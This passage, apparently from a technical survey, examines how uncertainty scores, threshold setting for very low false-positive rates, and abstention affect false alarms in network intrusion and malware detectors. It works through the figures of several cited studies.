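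*Trustable Network Intrusion Detection System through WisdomNet* shows the same drawback. Its method relies partly on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off and compares the outputs. The method reduced classification errors to zero, but only "at a substantial rejection rate".

### How many false alarms the flag adds

Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate (FPR) of f. It raises an alert on a share f of benign flows and passes the remaining 1 − f. If the novelty flag fires on a share u of those remaining flows, the two together raise false alarms at a rate of

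f + (1 − f)u

A common way to set the flag's threshold is to measure unfamiliarity on known traffic and choose the value that 99.5% of flows score below. The flag then fires on 0.5% of familiar flows, or about 5,000 a day on the example network. If the classifier's false positive rate is 0.1%, the combined rate is 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.5%, or about 0.6%, which raises the company's false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 6,000.

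That calculation assumes the flag fires as often on the flows the classifier passed as on benign traffic in general. If the flag also fires on every flow the classifier wrongly labelled malicious, the overlap reduces the total to about 5,000. In either case, the flag accounts for most of the alerts.

The classifier catches 19 of the day's 20 attack flows, so the uncertainty flag can catch at most one more. Even if it does, precision falls from 1.9% to about 0.3%. If each false alarm costs $10 and each missed attack flow costs $5,000, the company spends about $50,000 a day to save $5,000. The flag would save money if it caught more than ten attack flows a day that the classifier missed, which could happen during a break-in with new malware.

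This assumes that the traffic stays familiar. Suppose the company installs a video-meeting program that produces 2% of its flows, and the flag fires on half of them. Then u is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.5%, and the flag alone raises roughly 15,000 false alarms a day. Any threshold that prevents this also misses any new malware that looks less unusual than the program.

Disagreement among models has the same drawback in malware detection. Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, compared each program file's code with functions from known malware, then had a language model judge the file five times, with some randomness in each run. If the entropy of the five votes passed a threshold, the file went to a person.

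| Entropy threshold (bits) | FPR | Malware missed | Files sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.60 or lower | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.8% |

The FPR falls to about a tenth of its starting value as the threshold becomes stricter. But if benign files go to a person as often as malicious ones, the combined rate from the formula rises from about 3.7% in the first row to 15% in the last, and analysts would look at four times as many harmless files.

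The difference between the first two rows is puzzling. Five votes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives entropies of 0, 0.72 and 0.97. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 should therefore reject the same files. The first row makes sense only if Karbab set the threshold above 0.97, in which case disagreement among the votes sent no files to a person.

### Seven models on one dataset

Talpini and colleagues made one of the broader comparisons of uncertainty scores in intrusion detection. They used NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a dataset of 16.9 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. Each flow has 43 features, and 64% of the flows are attacks, of nine kinds. They removed addresses and timestamps but kept port numbers, which Zaro had dropped in case models learned the test set-up from them.

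They ran the experiment on three splits of the data, each withholding a different set of attacks as unknowns. The first withheld the three rarest kinds: backdoors, ransomware and man-in-the-middle attacks (where an intruder intercepts traffic between two machines). The second also withheld password guessing, denial of service and injection attacks. In the third, the models trained only on benign traffic and scanning, so all eight other kinds were unknown. They divided the known traffic into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

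The next table lists the seven models, with their accuracy at labelling known traffic in the first split.

| Model | How it scores unfamiliarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | Softmax probabilities | 91.8% |
| Energy-based | Same network, energy score | 91.5% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | How densely training flows fill that part of the inner layer | 92.6% |
| Bayesian neural network | Entropy over sampled weights | 96.6% |
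| Random forest | Entropy over 25 trees | 98.3% |
| Energy-based Flow Classifier | How poorly the flow fits a statistical model of each known class | 85.1% |
| Corrected Bayesian network | Bayesian entropy plus a distance penalty | 96.5% |

The corrected Bayesian network was the researchers' own design. They calculated each flow's Mahalanobis distance d in an inner layer and added nothing to its uncertainty if d was below the 99.5th percentile of familiar flows, written d*. Beyond that, they added

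2ε(σ(d/d* − 1) − ½)

where σ is the sigmoid function and ε is the highest possible entropy. A flow at twice the cut-off distance gains 46% of the maximum, and one at four times the distance gains 91%. They capped the sum at ε. The correction changes only the uncertainty, never the label, and it leaves nearly all familiar flows alone because few of them lie beyond the cut-off.

To check whether uncertainty indicated errors on known traffic, the researchers rejected the least certain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. As they rejected more, accuracy kept rising for the random forest and both Bayesian networks. For the three models built on ordinary networks, it rose at first and then fell, because some of their most confident predictions were wrong. An analyst who skipped these three models' most confident predictions would therefore miss some errors.

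For novelty detection, the researchers calculated the AUROC for telling unknown attacks from known traffic. They also calculated the area under the ROC curve for FPRs below 20%, scaled to equal the average share of unknown attacks caught over that range. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure and guessing scores 0.1.

| Model | Below 20% FPR, 3 unknown | 6 unknown | 8 unknown | Full AUROC, average of the three |
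|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Energy-based | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Energy-based Flow Classifier | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Corrected Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

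The random forest was the most accurate model, and it also did best at low FPRs with three and with eight unknown classes. Accuracy and novelty detection therefore need not conflict. But the least accurate model, the Energy-based Flow Classifier, came second with three unknown classes, so higher accuracy doesn't reliably mean better novelty detection. Its score fell to 0.23 with eight, which is a reason to distrust any result from a single split.

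The corrected Bayesian network was the most consistent model and had the highest average AUROC over the full range of false positive rates. The model that looks best depends partly on the range used. With three unknown classes, the Energy-based Flow Classifier had the highest full-range AUROC, at 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the random forest.

Talpini and colleagues treated 20% as the highest FPR an operator could accept, which would mean 200,000 false alarms a day on the example network. The random forest's score of 0.79 is a poor guide to its performance at an FPR that a company could handle, because a detector that caught nothing below an FPR of 1%, and 83% of unknown attacks at every higher rate, would also score 0.79.

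The FPR in this experiment is the share of all known traffic, including known attacks, that a model mistakes for unknown. In the first split, only 36% of the known flows were benign. A model could therefore have a low FPR mainly because it recognised familiar attacks, while flagging benign flows as unknown at a higher rate than the overall FPR.

Talpini and colleagues report expected calibration errors (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) between 0.78 and 0.82, which would mean very poor calibration. They conclude that all the models are well calibrated because these values are below 1, but the ECE cannot exceed 1, so nearly any model would pass this test. The values probably come from a calculation error. A random forest that was right 98.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.817 would have had an average confidence between 17% and 20%, barely above the 14% minimum for seven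 labels.

The study gives better evidence for using epistemic uncertainty to decide which flows to label. The researchers first trained the Bayesian network on 100,000 labelled flows, then repeatedly added the 100,000 flows with the highest epistemic uncertainty. With about 11% of the data, the network performed as well as it did when trained on the full set. Picking flows by total entropy or at random required more labels. The random forest needed about 10% of the data even with flows picked at random, and choosing them by uncertainty hardly helped.

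A company could stop the flag firing on its new video-meeting program the same way, by labelling some of the program's flows and retraining. It would have to use far fewer labels than this experiment, in which 11% of the training data was about 1.1 million flows.

### Withheld attacks and a different network

The SAFE-NID experiments show how much the choice of score can matter. Matejek and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network (a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer) to classify individual packets from the first 1,500 bytes of content and a few header fields. They used 52 million packets from UNSW-NB15 and 30 million from CIC-IDS2017. All three networks were more than 99% accurate on known traffic.

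They then left one kind of attack at a time out of the training data. The share of packets that the convolutional network labelled as malicious fell from 99.9% to 0.3% for password guessing against file-transfer servers, from almost 100% to 0.3% for password guessing against remote-login servers (SSH), and from 99.5% to 7.8% for infiltration, in which an intruder moves into the network from an infected machine. The researchers tested novelty detection on these three attacks because each had many packets and a large drop in detection.

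For the transformer, the table shows the share of withheld packets that each score flagged when the threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar packets.

| Withheld attack | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer password guessing | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Remote-login password guessing | 0.2% | 0.2% | 95% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 3% | 4% | 71% | 78% |

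The softmax and energy scores flagged fewer attack packets than familiar ones. For remote-login password guessing, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the transformer was usually more confident about this unfamiliar attack than about traffic it had trained on.

Matejek and colleagues conclude that scores based on internal values beat scores based on the output in every scenario, but their figures include an exception. In the convolutional network, softmax, which uses the output, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on remote-login password guessing, against 0.73 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.71 for the normalising flow. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the inner layer that worked best for each network, whereas a company would have to choose the layer without seeing the new attacks. The last layer often did worse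 in two of the three networks, which the researchers attribute to feature collapse.

Flagging 5% of familiar traffic would mean 50,000 false alarms a day on the example network, and Matejek and colleagues acknowledge that some networks could not tolerate losing that much traffic. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since the novelty score added 24 to 60 microseconds per packet. The transformer itself, however, took about 2,400 microseconds, roughly 17 times as long as the fully connected network.

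A second experiment tested a model on traffic from another network. The model was trained on UNSW-NB15, from 2015, and correctly labelled only 17.8% of the benign packets in CIC-IDS2017. Far more web traffic was encrypted by 2017, and the model mistook most of the benign packets for attacks.

With the novelty score's threshold set to flag 5% of familiar packets, the transformer and normalising flow together flagged 73% of the packets from CIC-IDS2017 as unfamiliar. Matejek and colleagues count this as success, and the flag would warn a company that the classifier's labels were unreliable. But half the test packets were benign, so even if the system flagged every attack packet, it must also have flagged at least 46% of the benign ones. On the example network, that would be about 460,000 flows a day. A company could use the flag as a signal to retrain the classifier, but it would be useless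 as a source of individual alerts.

### Rejecting 10%, 30% or half of the traffic

Rejecting more traffic catches more unknown attacks but also adds false alarms. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (2025), Meiri, Dubin and colleagues measured how quickly those false alarms increase. They trained a convolutional network on the direction and size of up to 100 packets per flow. One version separated malware from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, and another sorted benign traffic into eight applications with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73% and 74%, respectively, when the test included traffic from unfamiliar malware or applications.

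The researchers then scored how unfamiliar each flow was and rejected the most unfamiliar ones. One method, ODIN, divides the raw scores by a constant, changes the input slightly in the direction that raises confidence, then takes the top softmax probability. Familiar inputs usually gain more confidence from the change than unfamiliar ones. The other, GradBP, measures how strongly one more step of training on the flow would push on the network's inner layer, since an unfamiliar flow should push harder. These are the results for detecting malware.

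| Share of all flows rejected | ODIN: unfamiliar flows caught | ODIN: familiar flows rejected | GradBP: unfamiliar flows caught | GradBP: familiar flows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% | 82% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 33% |

At a 10% rejection rate, the methods perform almost equally. At 30%, GradBP does better, except in the task with eight applications, where ODIN caught 70% of unfamiliar flows and GradBP caught 59%. Meiri and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and that researchers should compare methods at several rejection rates.

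Rejection raised accuracy on the flows that remained. With GradBP, the malware classifier's accuracy rose from 79% at a 10% rejection rate to 93% at 30% and 99% at 50%. The 99% is higher than the 98% it had reached with no unfamiliar traffic, because rejection also removed familiar flows that the classifier would have mislabelled. Choosing among these rates by accuracy alone would therefore mean rejecting half the traffic.

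The rejection rate also depends on how much of the traffic is unfamiliar. Judging by the table, about a quarter of the test flows were unfamiliar. On the example network, at most 20 flows in a million belong to new attacks, so a threshold that rejected 30% of the test flows would reject about 12% of the network's flows, or 120,000 a day, nearly all of them benign. Meiri and colleagues note that raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30% can catch up to 50 percentage points more of the unfamiliar flows while rejecting fewer than 10 points more of the familiar ones. With GradBP, the increase in rejected familiar flows is 9 points, which would add 90,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

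The study was meant to show how novelty detection affects classifiers with different levels of accuracy, but its two classifiers also differ in their number of labels, training data and unfamiliar traffic. Any of these differences could explain why ODIN did better on one task and GradBP on the other. A simpler alternative, training the classifier with an extra "unknown" label, caught 86% of the unfamiliar malware while rejecting only 2% of familiar flows. But the researchers trained that label on traffic from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test flows, which a company cannot do for attacks nobody has seen.

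The flows that the scores missed matter most to a security team. At its best setting for detecting malware, ODIN rejected 31% of all flows and still missed 661 unfamiliar ones. All 661 were malware or benign traffic from the second dataset, and the classifier labelled 659 of them benign.

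## Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate

A detector needs a threshold to turn any of these scores into alerts. A company with calibrated probabilities can calculate the threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Most developers instead start from a target false-positive rate (FPR), because it determines how many false alarms the analysts will face. A low target is hard to meet because the threshold depends on a few unusual benign flows, and it is also hard to tell whether a detector has met it.

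### From a target to a threshold

A developer can choose the threshold as Zaro does, from the scores of held-out benign flows sorted from highest to lowest. With 100,000 benign flows and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, at most 100 flows may score above the threshold. The developer therefore sets the threshold at the 101st-highest score and alerts only on scores above it.

With a small sample, rounding alone moves the false-positive rate away from the target. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on AI agents, uses 1,140 sessions that should not raise an alert. A 1% limit allows 11.4 false alarms. The researchers took the 11th-highest score as the threshold and counted only sessions above it, which left ten false alarms, or 0.88%.

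Chance causes a larger gap. If the held-out flows happen to include fewer odd ones than usual, the threshold is too low, and the FPR later exceeds the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each, about half of them benign. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's FPR at or below 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true FPR above 5%.

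Their remedy is to allow fewer false alarms in the sample than the target implies. For n held-out benign items and a target α, the developer allows at most c false alarms, where c is the largest number that satisfies

P(c or fewer false alarms in n items, if the true FPR is α) ≤ δ

The chance that the true FPR exceeds α is then at most δ, usually set to 5%. The table applies the rule to a target FPR of 0.1%.

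| Held-out benign items | False alarms at exactly 0.1% | False alarms the rule allows | FPR in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | no threshold qualifies | – |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.083% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 947 | 0.095% |

The rule raises the threshold, which reduces detection, especially when the sample is small. With 1,000 benign items, even a threshold equal to the highest score cannot guarantee an FPR of at most 0.1%, because a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would raise no false alarms on them 37% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest score cannot give the guarantee, no lower one can, so every target FPR has a minimum sample size.

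### How many benign items a claim needs

Suppose a finished detector raises no false alarms on n benign items. If its true FPR is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 3/n, but not that it is zero.

| Upper limit on the FPR | Benign items needed, with no false alarms |
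|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The last row shows Axelsson's requirement of 1 in 100,000. The example network produces the required 300,000 flows in about seven hours, but checking that they are benign would take 10,000 hours at two minutes a flow.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to detectors that raise some false alarms, as most do. The 95% interval includes every possible true FPR except those with less than a 2.5% chance of producing at least as many false alarms as were observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of producing at most that many. A detector that raises three false alarms on 30,000 benign flows has an observed FPR of 0.01%, but the interval runs from 0.002% to 0.029%. On the example network, the detector could raise from 20 to 290 false alarms a day.

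The interval assumes that the items are independent and that the developer finalized the detector before testing it. Items drawn from network traffic are often not independent. If 30,000 flows come from 300 programs, and each program's flows all look alike, the sample may provide little more information than 300 independent items would.

### What published false-alarm rates can support

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, applied these calculations to published intrusion detectors that run partly on a quantum computer or a simulation of one. Of 25 articles selected in an earlier survey, 21 met their criteria. They could consult the methods of 15 but recover false-positive rates from only five, which gave 24 results.

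Eighteen of the 24 results were unsuitable for calculating an upper limit on the FPR. Ten came from what the original article described as training data, four came from a study whose researchers had adjusted their detectors after seeing the test results, and four were reported only as percentages, without counts. The other six came from two articles. In one of these results, the detector raised 12 false alarms on 6,000 benign items, an FPR of 0.2% with an upper limit of 0.32%. This was the only one of the six with an upper limit below 1%, and none had a limit below 0.1%.

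The other five results came from a single test set with 9,251 benign items. Even a detector with no false positives on that set would only support the claim that its FPR is below 0.03%. The best of the five detectors had an FPR of 3.3%, which would mean 33,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

None of the 15 articles whose methods were available stated a numerical target for a low FPR, so they did not miss a goal they had set. Quantum detectors are also a small part of the field, and slow simulations may keep their test sets small. But the arithmetic applies to any detector, and benchmark studies with a few thousand benign items are common. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues recommend publishing the number of benign and attack items alongside the rates, along with the data used to choose the threshold, which would let anyone calculate the limits.

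### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Malware researchers have had much larger test sets, but many used them incorrectly. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem on the two largest public collections at the time. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training and 200,000 for testing, half of them malicious. SOREL-20M, from the security company Sophos, has 20 million files, including 2.8 million benign ones in its test set.

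Every earlier malware study that Nguyen and colleagues knew of either read the threshold off the test set's ROC curve or did not say how it chose one. A threshold read off the test set always meets its target false-positive rate (FPR) on that set, but a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the files it will scan. When Nguyen and colleagues chose thresholds on separate validation files instead, the detection rate at a given FPR changed by more than 30% in some cases. An error of that size could make a detector that catches 60% of malware appear to catch 78%, or 42%. The error generally grew as the FPR fell, and it grew when they used fewer validation files.

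One suggested rule of thumb is that the reported detection rate is probably inaccurate if the number of test files multiplied by the false-positive rate is below 100.

Nguyen and colleagues also caught more malware at a very low FPR by averaging the scores of five neural networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. At an FPR of 0.001%, the average caught 80% of the malware in SOREL-20M, compared with a typical 69% for a single network. Overall accuracy rose only from 98.6% to 98.8%. Averaging probably helps most at low FPRs because the threshold there depends on the few benign files with the highest scores. A benign file that one network scores very high by accident gets a lower average if the other four score it lower.

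The result falls short of the paper's rule of thumb, since 0.001% of the 4.2 million test files is only 42. The evidence for a low FPR is stronger. With a threshold chosen on the validation files, the averaged networks raised 12 false alarms on the 2.8 million benign test files. That gives an upper limit of 0.0007% on the FPR, again assuming the files are independent.

### Adjusting each score by its uncertainty

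Averaging discards information about how much the models disagree. Nguyen and colleagues used the disagreement to calculate each file's epistemic uncertainty E and aleatoric uncertainty A, then adjusted its average score s:

adjusted score = s + aE + bA

They chose the weights a and b on the validation files to catch as much malware as possible at the target FPR, and aimed for 90% of that target to leave a margin. A second version applied an exponential function to each uncertainty, and a third used different weights for high and low scores. The table gives the first two versions' FPR on the SOREL-20M test files, with the detection rate in brackets. For LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees, they also averaged five copies.

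| Model and target FPR | No adjustment | First version | Exponential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 1% | 1.175% (80.6%) | 1.123% (81.3%) | 1.125% (81.5%) |
| LightGBM, 0.1% | 0.149% (52.6%) | 0.109% (53.2%) | 0.097% (53.4%) |
| Networks, 0.1% | 0.097% (94.4%) | 0.095% (94.7%) | 0.102% (94.5%) |
| Networks, 0.001% | 0.00042% (80.2%) | 0.00053% (80.5%) | 0.00060% (80.4%) |

The adjustment had little effect on detection. For the networks at the lowest target, the first version raised the detection rate from 0.802 to 0.805 but also increased false alarms from 12 to 15. A slightly lower threshold might have done the same.

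The adjustment had a larger effect on keeping to the target. Without it, LightGBM's false-positive rate exceeded the 0.1% target by half. With the exponential version, the rate fell just below the target and LightGBM caught slightly more malware. On the example network, that would mean about 970 false alarms a day instead of 1,490. The neural networks had already met their targets, and the exponential version pushed them slightly over at 0.1%.

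Nguyen and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement for all three versions, but their measure is the detection rate minus the proportion by which the FPR exceeds its target, so it combines changes in detection with changes in overshoot. At a 0.1% target, LightGBM's score rose from 0.03 to 0.53 almost entirely because the overshoot disappeared. On EMBER2018, the adjustment reduced the overshoot but did not eliminate it. LightGBM's FPR at the same target was 0.155% without the adjustment and between 0.138% and 0.143% with it.

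Uncertainty can therefore reduce false alarms as well as add them. A novelty flag raises an alert when the models' uncertainty is high. In the adjusted score, a negative weight on uncertainty lowers the score instead, so a benign file that some models score very high can fall below the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues interpret their results this way. The lower the target FPR, the less a developer should trust a high score that comes with high uncertainty.

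A negative weight on uncertainty is risky because new malware also tends to produce high uncertainty, so its scores would fall too. The EMBER2018 test set has 363 files from families missing from the training data, and two of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested were more uncertain about these files than about familiar malware. Choosing weights to maximise overall detection does little to prevent this, because such files are a tiny fraction of all malware.

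### Malware detectors since 2021

More recent studies report detection at low FPRs more often, but they still differ in how they choose the threshold. *EMBER2024* reports that its baseline classifier caught 94.5% of malware at an FPR of 1%, a figure read off the test set's ROC curve. The test set has 303,000 benign files, so an FPR target of 0.01% would allow about 30 false alarms, which is enough for a rough test, but a target of 0.001% would allow only about three, which is too few.

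*Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a LightGBM model that caught 97.5% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1% and 91.3% at 0.1%. It also reports that such detectors remain vulnerable to severe drift, a change in the data over time.

Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) describe their malware detector, S1Mal, in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*. S1Mal gives a language model a text description of a Windows program, asks it 32 questions about the program's behaviour, and combines the answers with a score computed from the model's internal values. They set thresholds for S1Mal and nine other detectors on 2,785 benign validation files, where a 1% target allowed 27 false alarms. On 6,126 other benign files, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0.95% to 1.91%, and nine of the ten exceeded the target.

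Chance explains much of this range, since a threshold that allows 27 false alarms in 2,785 files can easily have a true FPR anywhere between about 0.7% and 1.4%. The 1.91% probably also reflects a difference in software. Basciano and colleagues kept all versions of a program in the same part of the data, so the test files came from programs that weren't used to set the threshold. A company faces the same situation whenever it installs new software.

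At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, S1Mal caught 59% of the malware, compared with at most 47% for the other detectors. Basciano and colleagues read this figure off the test curve, where 0.1% is six benign files. They write that setting a threshold for 0.1% in advance would require tens of thousands of benign validation files.

The next table compares detection rates at different FPRs. For Nguyen and colleagues, and for S1Mal at 1%, the columns show the target FPR. The actual FPR was sometimes higher, such as 1.45% for S1Mal.

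| Detector | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, SOREL-20M (Nguyen and colleagues) | 97.8% | 94.4% | 90.2% | 80.2% |
| Five LightGBM models, SOREL-20M (Nguyen and colleagues) | 80.6% | 52.6% | 23.0% | 9.9% |
| 16 LightGBM models, EMBER2018 (Nguyen and colleagues) | 88.1% | 69.5% | 48.9% | – |
| LightGBM (*Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*) | 97.5% | 91.3% | – | – |
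| S1Mal (Basciano and colleagues) | 93.5% | 59.2% | – | – |

The rows are based on different files, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. They do show that a good detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is a poor guide to the detection rate at 0.1%. The detection rates of S1Mal and the LightGBM model above it differ by four percentage points at 1% and by 32 at 0.1%.

### When the files or the model change

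A threshold set on a large, carefully chosen sample can still fail once the files change. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a LightGBM model trained on three months of files and tested on the following eleven. A threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. On the example network, 0.62% would mean 6,200 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The model's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so it gave no sign of the problem.

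Benign software built with unfamiliar tools caused a much larger failure in the same study. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, flagged 0.09% of benign files built with the tools represented in its training data. The researchers withheld every program built with Microsoft's standard compiler from training, and MalConv flagged 29.9% of those programs at the same threshold of 0.5. It scored 18% of them above 0.999, so raising the threshold by any practical amount would not have solved the problem. A LightGBM model that used features of each file's structure still caught 99% of malware in the same test, which suggests that MalConv had learned to recognise the tools instead of the malware.

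In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors over a longer period. They trained the detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier, set the threshold for an FPR of 1% where the design allowed it, and kept it fixed for programs dated from 2019 to 2022. The best detector's F1, which combines precision and the detection rate, started at 0.99 and averaged 0.78 on the later programs. MalConv also started at 0.99 but averaged 0.52. Either false alarms or missed malware can lower F1, so a company would need to measure the two separately.

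Changing the model can also invalidate a threshold. Basciano and colleagues compressed the language model behind one of their detectors by storing its weights with fewer bits, as developers often do to save memory. The AUROC fell only from 0.992 to 0.986, but the scores shifted towards benign. At the old threshold, the detection rate dropped from 90% to 60% and the FPR from 1.9% to 0.4%. Each version of a model needs its own threshold, even if its ranking of files has barely changed.

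*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends monitoring the alert rate instead of the AUROC. Measuring the alert rate requires no labels, and on a network with few attacks it nearly equals the FPR. At the example company, a jump from about 1,000 alerts a day to 6,200 would be obvious within a day, and so would the sudden drop in alerts after someone installed a compressed model.

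## Abstaining and passing doubtful cases to analysts

A detector with a single threshold must label every item benign or malicious, however weak the evidence. A second threshold lets it abstain on items that score between the two and pass them to an analyst. The best settings for the thresholds depend on how much analyst time a review takes and how much harm a mistake does.

### The cheapest of three actions

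*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) gives the rule for when a classifier should abstain if all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of r, labelling an item with confidence c has an expected loss of 1 − c, so the classifier should abstain when c is below 1 − r. With r = 0.2, it labels only items with at least 80% confidence.

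Security mistakes don't all cost the same. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed attack costs 10 and a review costs 0.2, and that the analyst always finds the right answer. For a flow with probability p of being an attack, the average costs are:

| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Label it malicious | 1 − p |
| Label it benign | 10p |
| Send it to review | 0.2 |

A review is cheaper than the benign label when 10p is more than 0.2, so when p is above 2%. It is cheaper than the malicious label when 1 − p is more than 0.2, so when p is below 80%. Flows between 2% and 80% go to an analyst, and the detector labels the rest. In general, if a missed attack costs m times as much as a false alarm, the review band is

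r / m < p < 1 − r

Without the option of review, the detector would alert on any flow with an attack probability above 1/11, or about 9%. At exactly that probability, either label has an expected cost of about 0.91. At any other probability, the better label has a lower expected cost, so a review that costs more than 0.91 is never worthwhile and the review band disappears.

On a network with few attacks, good calibration limits how much work the rule can create. The example network has about 20 attack flows a day, so the probabilities a calibrated detector gives to a day's flows add up to about 20. At most about 1,000 flows can then have a probability of 2% or more, since 1,000 × 2% = 20. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. This limit doesn't apply to a detector trained on half attacks and half benign traffic until someone corrects its scores for the base rate.

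### How overconfidence empties the band

Overconfidence pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, out of the band. If training makes a detector's raw scores twice as large as they should be, it squares the odds, because the sigmoid function turns a raw score z into a probability with odds of e^z. The edges of the band, 2% and 80%, correspond to odds of 1 to 49 and 4 to 1, so such a detector places a flow inside the band only if its true odds are between 1 to 7 and 2 to 1.

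| Raw scores multiplied by | True attack probabilities that reach an analyst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% to 80% |
| 2 | 12.5% to 67% |
| 4 | 27% to 59% |
| 10 | 40% to 53% |

If one in ten of a group of remote logins is an attack, a calibrated detector gives each login a 10% probability of being an attack and sends them all to review. If the detector's raw scores are doubled, it gives each login 1.2% and labels them all benign. For every 100 such logins, the company then misses ten attacks at a cost of 100, while reviewing all the logins would have cost 20.

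Temperature scaling on familiar traffic can undo this kind of damage, but it probably can't help with the new malware. The malware scores 0.01, below the 0.02 threshold for review, so no analyst sees the flow, while the accounting program's harmless update scores 0.03 and goes to review. The malware would reach an analyst only if a missed attack did more than 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

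### When abstaining is just another alert

The upper threshold is useful only if the label "malicious" triggers something other than a review, such as blocking the connection. Suppose blocking a harmless flow disrupts $50 worth of work, a review costs $10 and a missed attack flow costs $5,000. Analysts then review flows with a 0.2% to 80% probability of being malicious, and the system blocks flows above 80% without review.

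At many companies, an alert only sends the case to an analyst and doesn't block anything. Any alert, real or false, then costs $10, the same as abstaining, so the rule needs only the lower threshold, 0.2%.

The company could still label some of its alerts "uncertain", which would change its statistics but not its analysts' work. On the example network, the detector with an FPR of 0.1% flags 1,019 flows a day. If the company labeled only the 110 highest-scoring flows "malicious" and the other 909 "uncertain", its analysts would still have 1,019 flows to review.

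| | One label for all flagged flows | Some flows called uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled malicious | 1,019, of which 19 attacks | 110, of which 10 attacks |
| Labelled uncertain | 0 | 909, of which 9 attacks |
| Reported FPR | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Precision of the malicious label | 1.9% | 9% |
| Flows for analysts to open | 1,019 | 1,019 |

The reported false positive rate (FPR) falls to a tenth, but the 900 false alarms no longer counted are in the review queue. Karbab's malware detector lowered its FPR partly by sending more files to a person.

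*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, divides the correct predictions of any classifier that can abstain into those it delivers and those it withholds, and divides its mistakes the same way. It then measures the share of mistakes that abstention removes and the share of withheld predictions that would have been mistakes. Higher is better for both. In the example, the detector made 1,001 mistakes before it could abstain, counting the one missed attack. Abstention withheld 900 of them, or 90%, and 99% of the predictions it withheld would have been wrong. Both figures look excellent, but the analysts open the same flows as before.

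The measures suit the systems that Zoppi and colleagues discuss, such as cars and trains, where a withheld prediction can trigger braking or warn the driver. Abstention is also useful in security when doubtful cases get a less demanding response than certain ones. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website that looks for fake accounts. The owner of a confidently flagged account has to submit proof of identity, while the owner of a doubtful one only has to solve a CAPTCHA, with no analyst involved.

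### Conformal evaluation

A detector's own probability is a poor measure of uncertainty when the data change. Barbero and colleagues studied an alternative called conformal evaluation, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017 in their system Transcend. Conformal evaluation judges a prediction by comparing the new item with past items that have the predicted label.

The method starts with a nonconformity score, which is higher the less an item resembles others with its label. For a random forest, the score can be the share of trees that disagree with the forest's label. For a linear classifier, it can be the negative of the distance to the class boundary, so that items near the boundary score highest.

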